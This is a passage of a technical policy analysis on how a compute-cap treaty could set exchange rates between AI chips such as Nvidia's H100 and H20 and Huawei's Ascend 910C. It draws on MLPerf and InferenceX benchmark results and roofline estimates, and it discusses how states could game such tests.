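| DLRM (recommendation) | Meta (US) | Training and inference | Mostly lookup tables | Memory capacity and scattered access |

Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that the October inference round added one test of answering questions from retrieved documents and another of AI agents on small devices. MLCommons is also preparing a benchmark for complete inference services, MLPerf Endpoints. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Nvidia has published preliminary Endpoints results on another open model, Kimi K3, but that MLCommons has not yet confirmed them.

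Working groups of company engineers and other volunteers choose the models. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* promises a "critical balance of perspectives" and invites new members, but does not explain how the group decides between candidate models. In late 2025 the group's chairs came from Meta and Nvidia. For each new test, a smaller task force picks the data, writes the reference implementation and sets the quality target. For GPT-OSS 120B, the task force used separate data for speed and accuracy and added checks to link the two (MLCommons, 2026).

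*Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) names the people who built that round's tests. Nvidia employees chaired or co-chaired three of the five task forces, including the one for GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek update and the one for the vision-language model. Meta chaired the recommendation task force, and Dell chaired the object detection task force. Nvidia was also the only chip maker with results on every new model. AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1 but told taekim that it intended to submit results later (*Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*).

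This doesn't prove that Nvidia chose models to suit itself. An AMD engineer co-chaired the whole inference group and worked on the GPT-OSS test, and Nvidia may simply have more engineers to spare. But a company that helps write a test learns about it early, and the reference implementation for DeepSeek-V3 uses Nvidia's own training software. China has little reason to accept a list produced this way as neutral, even though several of the models are Chinese.

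Chinese chips have rarely taken part. Alibaba's Hanguang 800 appeared in the first inference round, in November 2019. The Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology entered Huawei's Ascend 910 in the July 2020 training round, and Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University entered it in the June 2021 training round. Biren's BR104 and accelerators from Moffett AI appeared in the September 2022 inference round, and Moffett returned in 2023.

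Neither Huawei nor Cambricon, another large Chinese chip designer, was among the 24 organizations that MLCommons (2026) listed for the June 2026 training round. The accelerators in April's inference round came from AMD, Nvidia and Intel, according to taekim. Huawei's old MLPerf entries are little help in setting a rate today because they predate the 910C, and the tests then included image classifiers and translation models that MLPerf has since dropped.

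### The Chinese standards

China has its own benchmark rules, beginning with an industry standard, T/CESA 1169-2021. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body based in the United States, then published IEEE 2937-2022. According to its catalogue entry (IEEE, 2022), that standard covers test methods and metrics for AI servers, clusters and supercomputers, along with requirements for the testing tools. The Chinese government issued the national version, *GB/T 45087-2024* (2024), in November 2024 as a recommended standard.

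The 2022 standard has an American publisher, IEEE, but this does not make it independent of the Chinese standards. IEEE names Wei Bao as chair of the standard's working group. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, gives the same name as the contact for China's working group on AI chips and systems. Huawei leads that group, which counts the IEEE standard among its own projects. A Bao Wei is also listed among the main drafters of the national standard.

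Like MLPerf, GB/T 45087-2024 covers both training and inference and has a closed and an open mode. It also sets rules for disclosing test code. Its nine scenario types are image recognition, object detection, semantic segmentation (labelling each pixel of an image), recommendation, natural language processing, speech recognition, optical character recognition, face recognition and multimodal tasks. Most of these are narrower than the work a large language model does, though the standard's introduction also mentions large pre-trained models. If a treaty about frontier AI weighted each type equally, text models would have only a minor effect on the exchange rate.

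The drafters of China's national standard included Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, and the Chinese subsidiaries of Intel and AMD. SESEC's *China’s Efforts in Performance Benchmarking for AI Server Systems* also counts Nvidia among 16 participating manufacturers, but Nvidia does not appear in a machine translation of the final list of drafters. American companies have worked on the Chinese rules, and Chinese organizations have submitted to MLPerf. According to the national standard, some of its clauses may involve patents of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which has promised licences on reasonable terms. Negotiators should settle the patent question before borrowing those clauses for a treaty.

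The subcommittee behind the standard developed testing tools alongside it and set up a working group called AISBench. According to SESEC, 24 companies at an AISBench workshop in June 2024 agreed to help improve the standard and its tools and to build evaluations for particular industries.

The drafters also explained why they did not adopt MLPerf or one of nearly a dozen other benchmarks and specifications. One complaint was that tests with public models and data give too little information about servers for particular industries, such as finance. Another was that existing benchmarks measure only steady operation and ignore the real operating environment. SESEC's summary does not always specify which complaint applies to which benchmark, but it includes no complaint that MLPerf is biased toward American chips.

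The complaint about steady operation does apply to the DeepSeek-V3 training test. MLCommons found that the router overloaded some experts for about half of the original test run, because the benchmark divided text into tokens differently from DeepSeek. It adjusted the starting model so that the experts are balanced for more than 98% of the run. The adjusted test better represents a training run of several weeks, but it removes an imbalance that some chips might handle better than others. The parties could reasonably choose either version, as long as both run the same one.

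### Ways to select the models

The simplest procedure gives each side an equal number of nominations and some vetoes. Suppose state A uses H100s, state B uses its own accelerators, and each nominates three models. A wants B's chips to look fast, so it picks models on which they do 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 of an H100's work. B picks models on which its chips do 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The average of all six is 0.65. If each side may veto one of the other's nominations, A removes the 0.1 and B removes the 1.0, which raises the average to 0.7. Under a cap of one million H100s, B may then hold 1.43 million chips instead of 1.54 million.

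One veto is not enough if B can find two such models. With nominations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, one of the extreme results survives and the average falls to 0.6, which allows B 1.67 million chips. Such models might not be hard to find, because a model can depend on an operation for which B's engineers have never written fast code, and B could leave that code unwritten on purpose. The parties could require that every nominated model already has many users. They should also test all the nominations before anyone uses a veto, because B knows its own chips best and would otherwise have a better idea of which models to veto.

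If the reference models must be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, both sides can check that they are running the same model, and neither has to hand over a commercial secret. The large models in the 2026 MLPerf suites are open-weight. But if the leading companies keep their best models secret, the public ones may differ in structure from the systems the treaty is mainly about. The restriction also doesn't exclude models co-designed with particular hardware, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Pangu Pro MoE, which are both public.

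A synthetic model avoids designs that either side has already tuned for. The parties would agree on ranges for the number of layers, their width, the number of experts and the type of attention, and then draw a model at random shortly before the test. The model would not need training for a pure speed test, because a chip multiplies random numbers about as fast as learned ones. But an untrained model gives no useful answers, so nobody could check whether 4-bit arithmetic made them worse, and the parties would therefore have to fix the number format. They would also have to fix how many tokens go to each expert, since an untrained router may spread them differently from a trained one.

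The ranges could still be biased. Accelerators multiply numbers in blocks and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. If a layer is 2,100 numbers wide, a chip with blocks of 128 processes 2,176, while a chip with blocks of 256 processes 2,304, nearly 6% more. If the agreement allows only multiples of 256, the difference disappears. Developers usually choose widths that fill the blocks anyway, so a random width would penalize larger blocks for something that rarely happens. Synthetic models are probably more useful as a check than as the main test. If B's chip scores 0.5 on the nominated models and 0.8 on synthetic ones of similar size and structure, A has good reason to ask why.

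The parties could also survey how their chips are used and weight the tests accordingly. Suppose B's chip counts as 0.9 of an H100 in training and 0.5 in inference. If A uses 60% of its computing for training, its mix gives a rate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.74. If B uses only 30% for training, its mix gives 0.62. The parties would still have to agree on whose mix to use, and each government might regard its true shares as secret. Developers also pick models that run well on the chips they have, so tests based on B's usage would tend to give its chips a higher rate, and each chip would use up more of B's allowance.

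Popularity among benchmark submitters is a poor substitute for a survey. According to Kanter, Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, was still the most popular test in April's inference round. But in MLCommons' June announcement, a co-chair of the training group said all major new generative models of the previous two years had used sparse designs, often mixture-of-experts.

I expect most negotiators to combine these methods by letting each state nominate the same number of models from a pool of widely used open-weight ones, allowing a veto or two, and using synthetic models as a check.

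Any list of reference models the states choose will go out of date. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists seven training tests in version 5.0, from 2025, and only three of them were still among the seven tests in June 2026.

Replacing a reference model can change the exchange rate even if no chip has changed. If four models give rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.7. Replacing the last with a new model that gives 0.5 lowers the average to 0.6, which allows B to hold about 238,000 more chips. The agreement should therefore specify in advance when models will be replaced and who nominates the new ones, and the parties should run the old and new models side by side before the rate changes.

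## Setting prompt length, output length and response time for inference

Once the parties have a list of models, they must decide what requests the chips will answer and how quickly. These settings can matter more than the choice of model. On a simple theoretical estimate, Nvidia's H20 counts as 0.15 to 1.19 H100s on the same model, depending mainly on how many users share the chip and how much of the work is prefill.

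### The roofline model

That estimate comes from the roofline model, which engineers use to predict how fast a chip can run a task:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

"Operations per byte" is the number of operations a task requires for each byte the chip fetches from memory. If the number is low, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. Above a certain point, raising the number doesn't make the chip compute faster, because it is already running at its peak rate.

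In decode, the chip fetches each 16-bit (2-byte) parameter once per step and does two operations with it for every sequence in the batch. With a batch size of b, it does 2b operations for every 2 bytes fetched, or roughly b operations per byte.

In prefill, the prompt's tokens act like the sequences in a batch, so a single prompt of 5,000 tokens gives about 5,000 operations per byte. An H100 has a peak of 990 TFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), so it needs only 990 ÷ 3.35, or about 296, operations per byte to reach that peak. Arithmetic speed therefore limits prefill for all but the shortest prompts.

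Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches to reach the same number of operations per byte. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so the average expert handles 1/32 of the batch. A batch needs about 3,200 users to reach 100 operations per byte on the experts' parameters.

### The H20 and the Ascend 910C

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under US export controls, which then limited arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the H20's FP16 rate at 148 TFLOP/s, about 15% of the H100's. The H20's memory bandwidth is 4.0 TB/s, higher than the H100's.

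*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) reports that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100. In its *InferenceX Articles*, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis gives a bandwidth of 38.4 TB/s for a server with eight H200s, or 4.8 TB/s per chip. These figures imply about 750 TFLOP/s and 3.2 TB/s for the 910C.

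The roofline model then gives these rates in TFLOP/s for a dense model with 16-bit parameters:

| | H100 | H20 | H20 ÷ H100 | 910C | 910C ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, batch size 10 | 33.5 | 40 | 1.19 | 32 | 0.96 |
| Decode, batch size 100 | 335 | 148 | 0.44 | 320 | 0.96 |
| Decode, batch size 300 | 990 | 148 | 0.15 | 750 | 0.76 |
| Prefill | 990 | 148 | 0.15 | 750 | 0.76 |

Under a cap of one million H100s, a state could hold 840,000 H20s if the parties tested decode at a batch size of 10, and 6.7 million if they tested prefill. For the 910C the range is only 1.05 million to 1.32 million, because its arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth are both slightly lower than the H100's. If the parties only had to compare the 910C with the H100, they would not need to choose the settings as carefully.

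IFP says the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, citing a 2023 SemiAnalysis article. This advantage almost exactly matches the ratio of the chips' memory bandwidths, so in the roofline model it holds only for small batches. The H20 reaches its peak throughput at a batch size of 37, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44.

A request includes both prefill and decode, so the exchange rate also depends on the balance between prompt and answer length. With decode at a batch size of 10, a request with a 1,024-token prompt and an 8,192-token answer gives the H20 a rate of 1.16, based on the total time for both phases. Swapping the two lengths lowers the rate to 0.48, because most of the work is then prefill. The 910C's rate only falls from 0.95 to 0.90.

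These numbers depend on the accuracy of the specifications. TrendForce (2025) relayed reports that the 910C reaches up to 320 TFLOP/s in FP16, less than half the figure above. The 910C contains two of Huawei's older 910B processors, so the lower figure may describe only one of them. If it applied to the whole chip, the 910C's rate in prefill would be 0.32 instead of 0.76, while its rate in decode at a batch size of 100 would stay almost the same.

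### Long contexts

The table leaves out the keys and values that the model stores for earlier tokens. These are separate for each user, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the amount read per user as it does for parameters.

With Llama 3.1 405B, a request of 100,000 tokens has about 52 gigabytes of working data, which are the numbers stored for the earlier text. The parameters fill 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, so with 16 such requests the chips read about as much working data as parameters. Llama uses each stored number in 16 attention heads, which are parallel lookups into the earlier text, so the chips do 16 operations per byte of working data. The arithmetic on the parameters adds at most about 16 more. The total therefore stays below 32 operations per byte read, however many users the chips serve, which is too low for either the H20 or the H100 to reach its peak arithmetic speed. As a result,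 the H20's exchange rate against the H100 stays at 1.19 for any batch size.

DeepSeek-V3 behaves differently because all 128 attention heads in a layer work on the same compressed data, so each byte is used in roughly 240 operations. With long prompts and a large batch, arithmetic speed limits the H20 even in decode, and its exchange rate falls below 0.2. An agreement that specified 100,000-token prompts without naming the model would allow exchange rates that differ by a factor of six.

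Chips can also avoid much of this work by keeping the keys and values from earlier requests. SemiAnalysis's AgentX test replays real sessions of AI coding agents, with a median input of 140,000 tokens. In theory, the system could find 99.2% of a typical input in its cache, leaving about 1,100 tokens for prefill. The same request would mostly test arithmetic speed if the rules banned caching, but would depend more on memory capacity and the links that move stored data if they allowed it.

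### The 60% estimate for the 910C

The best-known comparison of a Chinese accelerator with an American one puts the 910C at 60% of the H100's performance. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* attributes the figure to DeepSeek researchers and says it is for inference, but gives no model, batch size, prompt length or number format.

Qi, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, traced the figure to an article by AGIHunt, an account on the Chinese app WeChat. Qi gives it as "up to 60 percent" in "reasoning tasks". The word "reasoning" may be due to translation, since the Chinese word for inference, *tuili*, also means reasoning, but "up to" makes the claim weaker.

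The link to DeepSeek is also weak. TrendForce notes that AGIHunt quoted "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin" on the reliability of Chinese chips in training, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* calls Jin an AI industry figure. xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* attributes the 60% to since-deleted DeepSeek reports.

The 60% figure has changed as other writers have used it. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, says in one place that the 910C performs 60% as well as the H100, and in another that the H100 is 60% better, which would make the 910C worth 0.625 of an H100. In an appendix, the 60% is relative to the H200, which has 43% more memory bandwidth than the H100. McGuire also uses the figure to argue that the H200 is far better at training, although the original claim was about inference.

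An estimate of 0.6 is lower than anything the roofline model predicts for the 910C. Immature software could explain this, and Tom's Hardware reported that hand-written code would improve the result. A difference in number formats might also explain it. If the H100 ran the model at 8 bits and the 910C at 16, the 910C would have to read twice as many bytes, and its rate in decode would be about 0.48. But Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* says DeepSeek has run its models on 910Cs by converting them to 8-bit integers, so the formats may have been the same size.

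Huawei and the Chinese startup SiliconFlow claim in a technical paper that the CloudMatrix 384 outperformed systems of H800s and H100s on DeepSeek-R1, according to Tom's Hardware. A comparison of whole systems gives an exchange rate only if it accounts for the number of chips in each. Still, published claims about the 910C range from 60% of the H100's performance to better than parity. A cap of one million H100s would allow about 620,000 more 910Cs at a rate of 0.6 than at the roofline's 0.96. That difference is too large for a treaty to rely on the poorly documented 60% estimate.

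### How response time limits the batch size

A larger batch raises throughput, but each step takes longer, so every user waits longer for the next token. A limit on response time therefore sets the largest batch a chip's owner can use.

For example, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, can run on a server with eight H100s or one with eight H20s. At 16 bits each, the parameters fill 140 gigabytes. The H100 server can read 26.8 terabytes per second from memory, or 214 gigabytes in 8 milliseconds. Reading the parameters leaves 74 gigabytes for users' keys and values. If each user's keys and values fill 2 gigabytes, which is enough for about 6,000 tokens, the server can serve 37 users. The H20 server can read 256 gigabytes in the same time and can serve 58.

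With more time per step, arithmetic starts to limit the H20 server, because each token requires about 156 billion operations, including those for attention. At 80 ms per step, both servers run out of memory capacity before they reach the time limit.

| Time limit per token | Users, H100 server | Users, H20 server | Tokens/s, H100 server | Tokens/s, H20 server | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
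| 8 ms | 37 | 58 | 4,625 | 7,250 | 1.57 |
| 15 ms | 131 | 113 | 8,733 | 7,533 | 0.86 |
| 80 ms | 250 | 314 | 10,469 | 7,590 | 0.72 |

At 8 ms, the H20's advantage is larger than its 19% lead in memory bandwidth. Both servers have to read the same 140 gigabytes of parameters in every step, so a modest difference in total bandwidth becomes a big percentage difference in the bandwidth left for serving users.

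By contrast, a limit on the time to the first token favors the H100, because that delay is mostly prefill. Even at its peak rate, the H20 server needs 3.5 seconds to process a 30,000-token prompt, while the H100 server needs about half a second. If the agreement required the first token within 2 seconds, the H20 server would fail the test unless its owner could spread each prompt over more chips.

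Real chips fall short of these estimates, especially at high speeds. SemiAnalysis calculates that a server with eight Nvidia B200s, which can read 64 TB/s, could in theory give a single user 3,047 tokens per second on GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, at 4 bits per parameter. At 8 bits the limit would be about half that. The fastest 8-bit result SemiAnalysis measured on such a server was 494 tokens per second. Reaching that speed required TileRT, special software that keeps one program running on the chips instead of starting thousands of small ones for each token. The best 8-bit result with ordinary software was 136. A test that required very fast answers would therefore largely compare software overheads.

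### MLPerf's scenarios and limits

MLPerf's inference tests have several scenarios. In the offline scenario, the system has all the requests from the start and can process them in any order, with no limit on response time. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random moments and the system has to meet two limits, one on the time to the first token and the other on the time per output token after that. The interactive scenario works in the same way but has tighter limits. For these two scenarios, MLCommons applies the limits at the 99th percentile, which means that only 1% of the measured times may exceed them:

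| Model | Scenario | Time to first token | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Server | 3 seconds | 80 ms |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Interactive | 2 seconds | 15 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2 seconds | 80 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Interactive | 1.5 seconds | 15 ms |

A limit of 80 ms per token requires at least 12.5 tokens per second for each user, and a limit of 15 ms requires at least 67. In the interactive test of DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons also allows speculative decoding, in which the system predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together.

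In the speed test for GPT-OSS 120B, the model summarizes medical articles. The prompts average 5,000 tokens and the answers 1,250. MLCommons checks that the average answer length is within 10% of the reference implementation's. Without that check, a system that gave shorter answers would do less work per request and might look faster or slower than it is.

For the April 2026 round, NVIDIA reported 1,096,770 tokens per second on GPT-OSS 120B in the server scenario and 677,199 in the interactive one. If both results used the same number of chips, the interactive scenario's tighter limits reduced throughput by 38%. NVIDIA's summary doesn't give the number of chips for either result.

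For DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA does give throughput per chip on its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, in two successive rounds:

| | Offline, tokens/s per GPU | Server, tokens/s per GPU | Server ÷ offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 round | 5,842 | 2,907 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, April 2026 round | 9,821 | 8,064 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2025 round | 224 | 170 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, April 2026 round | 271 | 259 | 0.96 |

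In 2025, the server limits halved the throughput on DeepSeek-R1. Six months later they reduced it by only 18% on the same type of hardware, because the software had improved. A treaty exchange rate measured under a response-time limit may therefore go out of date faster than one measured offline. If a rival's chip had matched the GB300's server result in 2025 and its software had not improved, the chip's exchange rate would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.36.

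In the interactive scenario, NVIDIA reported 250,634 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1. If that came from a single rack, it would be about 3,500 per GPU, or 43% of the server result. MLPerf has interactive results for this model only on NVIDIA's platform, so they can't be used to compare vendors.

### Measured comparisons across speeds and lengths

SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark that fills part of this gap. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes its first version, which ran every night on Nvidia and AMD chips. SemiAnalysis later renamed the benchmark InferenceX. It uses three combinations of prompt and output length: 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out for chat, 1,024 in and 8,192 out for reasoning, and 8,192 in and 1,024 out for summarizing. The prompts were random tokens, so the chips could not reuse cached work.

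For each combination, SemiAnalysis varies the number of simultaneous users and the way the model is split among the chips. It plots each chip's throughput against the speed each user sees. The resulting curve, the Pareto frontier, includes only the settings that no other setting beats on both measures.

In one SemiAnalysis example, raising speed along a single curve from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU.

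Two vendors' curves can also cross. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues found that AMD's MI325X was ahead of Nvidia's H200 at summarizing with GPT-OSS 120B when each user received fewer than 110 tokens per second, and that the H200 was ahead above that rate. But on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in a 4-bit format, Nvidia's B200 clearly beat AMD's MI355X at all three combinations of prompt and output length.

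Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, compared AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's B200 on DeepSeek-R1. With 8-bit numbers and comparable software, AMD's chip was slightly ahead in the middle of the curve and slightly behind at both ends. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's chip was well ahead. They blamed AMD's software, which handled individual optimizations well but combined them badly.

The exchange rate between two Nvidia products of the same generation can vary widely with response speed. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a GB200 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs, produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in a system built from eight-GPU servers. At 130 tokens per second per user, the two produced nearly the same number per GPU, because the batches were small enough to fit in one eight-GPU server.

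More recent figures show how far the rate can move while the ranking stays the same. They come from three companion SemiAnalysis pages: *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs MI355X*, which interpolates between measured points; *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X*; and a comparison on AgentX.

| Nvidia chip and workload | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s per Nvidia chip | Tokens/s per MI355X | MI355X ÷ Nvidia chip |
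|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 12,350 | 7,592 | 0.61 |
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1 | 167 | 4,744 | 1,909 | 0.40 |
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1 | 240 | 961 | 538 | 0.56 |
| GB200, DeepSeek-R1 | 93 | 11,532 | 7,706 | 0.67 |
| GB200, DeepSeek-R1 | 162 | 4,192 | 2,021 | 0.48 |
| GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro (AgentX) | 78 | 67,911 | 36,512 | 0.54 |

Nvidia's chips are ahead in every row, but the exchange rate varies with the speed the parties choose. Under a cap of one million GB300s, the other side could hold 1.63 million MI355Xs at 95 tokens per second and 2.48 million at 167. At 240, the rate moves somewhat back toward its level at 95, which a negotiator could not have predicted from the first two speeds.

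Nvidia and AMD both supplied hardware and engineers for InferenceMAX, but the rules still had a gap. Nvidia had included a warm-up phase in its DeepSeek test, and AMD noticed late that it could have done the same. The companies and SemiAnalysis agreed to ban warm-up and make the test up to five times as long. Rival governments would probably find it harder to settle such a dispute during testing.

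### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Large AI companies often run prefill on one group of chips and decode on another, so each group can use the settings that suit its phase. Engineers call this disaggregated serving. Patel and colleagues report that the leading American laboratories work this way.

Huawei has gone further and designed a chip for each phase. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT contain the same compute die. The 950PR, meant for prefill, has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and the 950DT has 4 TB/s. If both run at the same peak rate, a 950PR is worth one 950DT in prefill and 0.4 of one when memory bandwidth limits decode.

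Testing the 950PR and 950DT separately would underestimate the capacity of a state that owns both. Suppose that prefill for a request takes 1 second on either chip, and decode takes 1 second on a 950DT and 2.5 seconds on a 950PR. The 950DT alone completes 0.5 requests per second and the 950PR alone about 0.29, for a total of 0.79. If the 950PR does all the prefill and the 950DT all the decode, the pair completes one request per second, 27% more than that total. The parties could test such pairs as a system, but they would have to know roughly how many of each chip the state owns.

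They should also count every chip in the system. Patel and colleagues divide output tokens by the number of decode chips alone in some of their charts of disaggregated systems. That can be useful to an engineer, but a treaty that did the same would not count the prefill chips, and a state could improve or worsen its rate by moving chips between prefill and decode.

### One point, several points or the whole curve

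The test that needs the fewest runs uses a single prompt length, output length and response-time limit, such as 5,000 tokens in, 1,250 tokens out and at most 15 ms per output token. Each side runs it once for each model, and the ratio of the two sides' results is the exchange rate. But each side will know which settings favor its own accelerators.

Nvidia and AMD have already had this argument over the same public data. In March 2026, Nvidia presented InferenceX results for DeepSeek-R1 in which its GB300 did far better than AMD's chip. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) objected that the number format, the amount of speculative decoding and the short prompts and answers all favored Nvidia. AMD then used 8-bit numbers without speculative decoding, and on those settings its MI355X had a lower cost per token than the GB300 at 60 or more tokens per second per user. A treaty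 would compare throughput per chip, so AMD's cost result doesn't carry over directly. At 95 tokens per second in the table above, the GB300 produces 63% more tokens than the MI355X, although the two chips' costs per token are within 6% of each other.

A single tight limit is also easy to exploit. Suppose a state wants its H20 servers to look slow and adds a hidden delay of 3 ms to every step. With the 8 ms limit in the earlier example, only 5 ms remain for reading memory, so the server can serve 10 users instead of 58 and its measured throughput drops by 83%. With the 80 ms limit, the same delay reduces throughput by only 7%. An offline test has no limit to exploit, though a state could still slow its chips in other ways.

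Measuring the whole curve leaves much less room for this kind of gaming, and it would show a sudden drop that would be unlikely in a chip not designed to game the test. But it takes more work. Even a modest version of InferenceMAX's method, with its three combinations of prompt and output length, five numbers of simultaneous users and four ways of splitting the model, requires 60 runs for each model on each chip. The second version of the benchmark used close to 1,000 GPUs. A curve also doesn't give an exchange rate by itself, so the parties still have to decide which range of speeds counts and what to do where one chip is too slow to have any result.

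Testing at several fixed response speeds is a reasonable compromise, as long as the speeds are far enough apart. For DeepSeek-R1, Patel and colleagues found that a typical commercial provider served each user about 35 tokens per second, while one fast service offered 167. Chen and colleagues put the practical range for GPT-OSS 120B at 150 to 200 tokens per second, well above the minimum in MLPerf's interactive scenario. The workloads should also include an offline test, because developers use inference to generate training data, with no user waiting for the output.

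The parties could, for example, test each model in three modes (offline, at 35 tokens per second and at 150 tokens per second), first with long prompts and short answers and then with short prompts and long answers. They would combine the six results for each model under a rule agreed beforehand. To make it harder to design a chip or a delay around a known limit, they could agree only on ranges for the speeds and lengths and draw the exact values by lot shortly before the test. Either side could also ask for a full curve if the six results looked odd.

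## Setting batch size, cluster size and parallelism for training

The inference tests measure throughput in tokens per second. Training needs a different measure, because a chip's owner can process more tokens per second and still take longer to train an equally good model.

### Why MLPerf times the whole run

In each training step, the chips process one batch of examples and then adjust the parameters once. A larger batch gives the chips more work between adjustments, which raises throughput. But beyond a certain size, the extra examples do little to improve each adjustment, so training takes more examples in total.

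*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that ResNet-50, an image classifier, reached its target accuracy after about 64 passes through the data with about 4,000 images per batch. With about 16,000, it could need more than 80 passes, which increased the computation by 30%. If the larger batch also raised throughput by 20%, the chips would score 20% higher on a throughput test, but the training run would take 8% longer.

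In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested 35 combinations of model, data and training method. In all of them, as the batch size increased, the number of training steps needed first fell in proportion, then more slowly, and finally not at all. The batch size at which the steps stopped falling varied greatly. The models were small by today's standards, so the numbers don't carry over to a frontier model.

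MLPerf therefore measures the time a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. The clock starts when the system first touches the data and stops when the model reaches the target on examples kept aside for validation. This also catches number formats that are fast but imprecise, since the damage may appear only late in a run. But the measured time includes delays that have little to do with the accelerator. Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission*, report that using fewer processes to load the data cut each validation from 15 minutes to three.

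### Repeated runs and convergence rules

Two runs with the same settings rarely take exactly the same time, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. MLPerf requires several runs of each test, discards the fastest and the slowest, and averages the rest. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* lists the minimum number of runs in an earlier round, from three for a large language model, which leaves only the middle result, to 40 for medical image segmentation.

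MLCommons estimates that an error of very roughly 5% in either direction remains for most tests. If B's chip is really worth 0.8 of A's and each result can be off by up to 5% either way, the measured rate could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88. Under a cap of one million of A's chips, B could then hold between 1.13 million and 1.38 million. More runs would narrow the range, and so would better test design. For the GPT-OSS 20B test, MLCommons removed variation that came from shuffling the validation data, an unstable training algorithm and inconsistent starting parameters.

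Submitters to that test may change only three settings: the batch size, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the length of the warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually. MLCommons allows the same three changes in its Llama 3.1 8B test, but the results must match its reference convergence points. Each point is the number of examples the reference implementation needs to reach the target at a given batch size. A submission that needs fewer examples may have changed the task, so MLCommons has rejected such results or converted them to the expected number of examples.

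Settings can matter more than the hardware. HPE, a server maker, trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target on a single rack of Nvidia GPUs in MLPerf's open division. According to HPE's account in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, the run took 475 minutes at first, 158 with a shorter warm-up, and 50 with a smaller batch as well. If only one side could make these changes, the exchange rate between two identical racks would be 9.5 to 1.

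MLPerf's rules guard against results that are too fast, but a state under a cap would prefer slow ones. If B chose a learning rate that made the model need 30% more examples, its measured rate would fall from 0.8 to 0.62. The parties should therefore agree beforehand on the number of examples needed at each batch size, using the reference implementation, and then calculate

training time = examples needed at that batch size ÷ examples processed per second.

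B would gain nothing from bad convergence settings, and a very large batch would still count against the chips that used it. Each side would also have to complete at least one full run to show that its software and number format can train the model to the agreed quality.

### The DeepSeek-V3 test

MLPerf's DeepSeek-V3 test is probably the closest public precedent for a treaty's training test, because it specifies a large mixture-of-experts model in detail. It uses sequences of 4,096 tokens, which is short for a modern model. At that length, attention adds about 14% to the arithmetic done with the model's parameters, compared with about 110% at 32,768 tokens. Short sequences help chips with little memory, because a chip has to store intermediate results for a sequence until it has calculated how to adjust the parameters. They also avoid the need to split a sequence across several chips, which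 would require fast links.

A batch must contain at least 15,360 sequences, or about 63 million tokens. MLCommons found that the model ran efficiently even with batches of 512 to 2,000 sequences, but gave three reasons for the higher minimum:

- DeepSeek's own batches grew to 15,360 during training.
- Submitters can't get a flattering result from a tiny batch that nobody would use in production.
- MLCommons had established a rule that keeps training stable at this scale. The learning rate is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ × √(batch size ÷ 16,384).

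A large batch helps a state that has to use many weak chips or a slow network. On 2,048 chips, a batch of 2,048 sequences gives each chip an average of one sequence to process before the cluster combines the results, while a batch of 15,360 sequences gives each chip 7.5. MLCommons' third reason may not apply to other models, since Shallue and colleagues found no simple rule for the learning rate that held for all of their workloads.

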